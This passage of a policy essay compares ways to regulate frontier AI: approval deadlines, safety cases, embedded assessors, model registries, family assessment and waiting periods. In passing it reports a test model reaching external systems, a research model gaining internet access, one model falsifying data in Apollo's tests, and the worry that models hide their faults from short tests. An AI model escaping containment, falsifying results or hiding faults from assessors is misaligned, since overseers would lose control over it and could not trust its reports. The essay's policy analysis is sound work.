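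The rule for missed deadlines would therefore matter as much as the standard the office applies. The 1938 law that made American drug companies submit evidence of safety gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If the office missed its deadline, an AI model could go on sale automatically, as new chemicals did before 2016, or wait until the office finished. A compromise would be to allow limited use after the deadline, for example by selected organisations, which is how Anthropic voluntarily released Claude Mythos Preview.

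Approval can't wait for studies that last a year, so a regulator would have to approve some models on the condition that developers finish the studies later. Drug companies have often been slow to finish such studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research five years later. Most AI models would be out of service after five years. Developers would have a stronger reason to finish if the approval expired unless the results arrived on time.

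### Safety cases and outside checks

Under the second option, the developer writes the argument that its model is safe and outsiders examine it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that companies should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes turning these documents into full safety cases as an aspiration, because each advance in a model's abilities adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

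In August, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

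The rules it published on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, divide a model's life into three stages:

- During research, the model stays in a closed environment without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Before staff can use it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely.
- Before customers can use it, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and against misbehaviour on a large scale.

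A model must pass a review to move from one stage to the next, so some of the assessment happens before internal use. A rule about public release would not cover internal use.

The company still decides whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, could accept or reject its advice. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so its own reviews can stop a release. But if its leaders misjudged a model or gave in to commercial pressure, no outsider could overrule them.

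Outside assessors are getting better access, though. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work as "embedded" assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors have a secure workspace at the company, a procedure for settling disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Such access could help with METR's biggest worry, that a short test can't show whether a model has become better behaved or just better at hiding its faults. But no law makes the company wait if the assessors are late.

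Experience with REACH suggests that checking safety cases would become the bottleneck, as checking dossiers did at ECHA. There are far fewer AI developers than chemical companies, but each safety case is likely to be longer and less standard than a chemical dossier. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no American agency has the position or resources to audit AI. They add that governments have found it notoriously hard to keep private auditors independent of the companies that pay them. Close oversight can also require a large staff. In banking, Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of more than 60,000 examiners at American government agencies in 2022.

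An office that can't check every case can check a sample, provided that the penalties are large enough. If each false report has a chance of being found out, the expected cost of making one is:

expected penalty = chance of discovery × fine

Suppose officials check 20 per cent of reports, the share that European law requires ECHA to check, and detect every false report they check. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty for one violation is $200,000, which is tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million and the expected penalty is $120 million. Courts would often impose less than the maximum, and a damaged reputation may cost a company more than the fine. Even so, spot checks are unlikely to deter a large developer if the fine does not rise with the company's revenue.

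OpenAI has backed two California bills that would help increase the supply of assessors, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. It has also proposed capability thresholds that no developer could cross without first showing adequate safeguards. The proposal would start with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

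### Registration and triage

A less laborious approach is to collect basic facts about every powerful model and fully review only the most worrying. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to register each frontier model before release, but not to obtain a licence. An entry would describe the model's size, training data, computing power, security and functions, and the results of any tests the developer had run. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models are registered, so a developer that didn't register would lose customers as well as face a fine.

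The EU has part of such a system. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, the Act's computing threshold. It also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to carry systemic risk.

Developers could release a model before anyone read its entry, so a slow office would not delay releases. Registration could still miss a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria for registration may not track risk, and computing power has the same weakness as tonnage does for chemicals. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger general one. Developers can also reach the same abilities with less computing power as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the dangerous models.

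EPA's inventory gave it little basis for choosing which chemicals to examine, whereas ECHA could sort its high-volume chemicals because companies had to submit test data as well as names. An AI registry would therefore need results from a few standard tests. McKernon and colleagues want to keep the burden light by collecting mostly information that developers already have, but a developer that had never tested its model for dangerous biological capabilities would have nothing to report about them. A short list of compulsory tests would add to that burden but make triage much more useful. As with quick chemical tests, the office should also fully review a random sample of the models that pass.

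### Assessing a family of models

Many new models are revisions of older ones, so an assessor could examine the first model in a family thoroughly and then check each successor only for changes. The EU's voluntary code already lets a developer skip some work on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. McKernon and colleagues would apply the same idea to their registry by having developers keep full entries only for the most capable models in a family.

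The savings could be large. Suppose an office receives 16 models a year from four families, and checking a successor takes a fifth of the work of a full assessment:

4 full assessments + (12 successors × 0.2) = 6.4 assessments' worth of work

That is 60 per cent less than assessing all 16 in full. If a check is late, the office could let customers keep using the previous model until the check on its successor is finished. Customers would lose little, because the two models should be similar.

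Deciding what counts as a new model is difficult, since retraining or new software can change a model's risks without changing its name. Carpenter and Ezell also note that someone may build a new model almost identical to an existing one. A rule based on names would miss the changed risks in the first case and treat the nearly identical models in the second as different.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the office lets each successor give harmful answers up to 5 per cent more often than the model before it. After eight successors, the rate could have risen by:

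1.05⁸ − 1 = 0.48, or 48 per cent

If the office compares each new model only with its predecessor, small changes could add up to a large one without any single step looking alarming. The office can prevent this by comparing every successor with the last model that had a full assessment, and by requiring a new full assessment after a set time or number of versions.

Aviation shows how reviewing only the changes can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 by amending the certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967. Flight-control software in the new version contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. *Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation as a template by noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010, a count that leaves out both crashes. Aviation's wider safety record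 is still very good, but a regulator that reviews only the changes has to recognise which ones matter.

Family assessment would probably work best for cheaper or lightly revised versions of a model. Chemists can compare two molecules atom by atom, but similar molecules, such as ethanol and methanol, can still differ surprisingly in toxicity. No one can yet read a new model's abilities from its parameters, so the office would need to run at least some tests on every successor.

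### Slowing down to match

All of these rules try to make assessment faster or narrower. The alternative is to slow the arrival of new models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. It said competition discourages companies and countries from doing so alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

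On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the start moved from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security that protects its parameters from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which he calls very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

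Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of this kind for all frontier developers, initially 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop AI models from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

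The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Waiting periods would do more if they stayed in place:

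| Waiting period before research use | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week delay has an even smaller effect because it postpones one stage of training while other research continues.

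In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver needs to stop the car.

How long a measure postpones dangerous abilities is not the same as how much it helps assessors, though. The six-week delay gives them almost nothing new to work with, because no one can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has been releasing a model about every 25 days, so the delay might spare assessors at most:

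42 days ÷ 25 days = 1.7 models

That is a one-time reduction, after which models would arrive as fast as before. There might be no reduction if Anthropic kept improving and releasing models it had already pretrained.

A 90-day waiting period would be more useful because assessors could finish a three-month study before the model began helping to build its successors. But Amodei's proposal wouldn't stop customers from using the model in the meantime, so it deals with only part of the danger. It also requires outsiders who can see how a company uses its models internally, which is one reason he wants embedded evaluators in every frontier company.

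Lifland supports waiting periods but would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. His group has argued that, for now, the pace should not depend on safety cases. One advantage of a limit is that inspectors can measure computing power, whereas someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing. But a limit would apply equally to careful and careless developers.

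The government can also turn one company's voluntary restraint into a rule for everyone. After one company decided to give up PFOS, EPA set limits on the rest. The government could similarly require an AI developer's competitors to adopt the waiting period that the developer had set for itself. But EPA could act fairly easily because the main producer of PFOS had already left the market, whereas AI developers would still have a great deal to lose.

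### The case against gates

The strongest measures, approval and enforced delay, would keep useful products from people. Amodei, who opposes a complete pause, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medical research greatly. Lifland replies that companies should stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because no one yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. For ordinary releases, requiring approval or a delay would do less harm than either argument implies, because customers can keep using the previous model and would always be 60 days behind if every model waited 60 days.

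However, the previous model may be more dangerous than the new one. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Delaying Astra would have left customers with the less honest model, just as slow reviews of new chemicals can keep older, more toxic ones in use. Astra was also much better at hacking, so a regulator would have had to weigh that risk against the risk of more falsified data.

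A second objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could reduce competition and concentrate the benefits of AI in a few firms. *Certified Safe* answers that only a handful of companies can afford to train the models that would need a licence, and that training already costs more than the testing would. California's revenue threshold also spares small developers the heaviest duties. The argument about training costs will weaken if training gets cheaper, as Carpenter and Ezell think it might. A rule that covers only new models would also help established companies, because their older models could stay on sale without review. An early deadline for reviewing those models would remove most of that advantage.

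The objection that the tests aren't ready is harder to answer. Carpenter and Ezell consider it perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval. They cite the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI regulator could approve a dangerous model because no one had imagined the danger, and its approval might make people trust the model more. If a law required strong evidence for each refusal, a developer could also challenge the regulator in court, as companies challenged EPA over asbestos and methylene chloride.

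Lifland accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgments, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh their own profits against the public's safety. The history of drug regulation also suggests that tests can improve after regulation begins. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to remove dangerous drugs from sale, but not to require approval before they were sold. That power came decades later, as pharmacology and clinical trials developed. Regulators have since learned to use early signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could learn in the same way from lighter rules on reporting and registration. They concede that this is a poor plan for harms too severe to recover from.

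Strict rules might also drive developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with cheaper requirements to attract laboratories and data centres, and companies already launch some new chemicals outside the United States to avoid EPA's queue. A rule on sales reduces this incentive, because a company has to meet it wherever it trains the model. REACH applies to imports for the same reason, although inspectors still find many imports that break the rules. Other countries may also become stricter. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider its rules tougher.

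Neither reply deals with a rival government that wants powerful AI for itself. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait before public release would not necessarily reduce that lead, since developers could keep building the next model while they waited. A wait before research use would reduce it, and the effect would grow, because each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, a third to two-thirds of the lead. Amodei thinks the United States can accept some delay if it also restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down as well.
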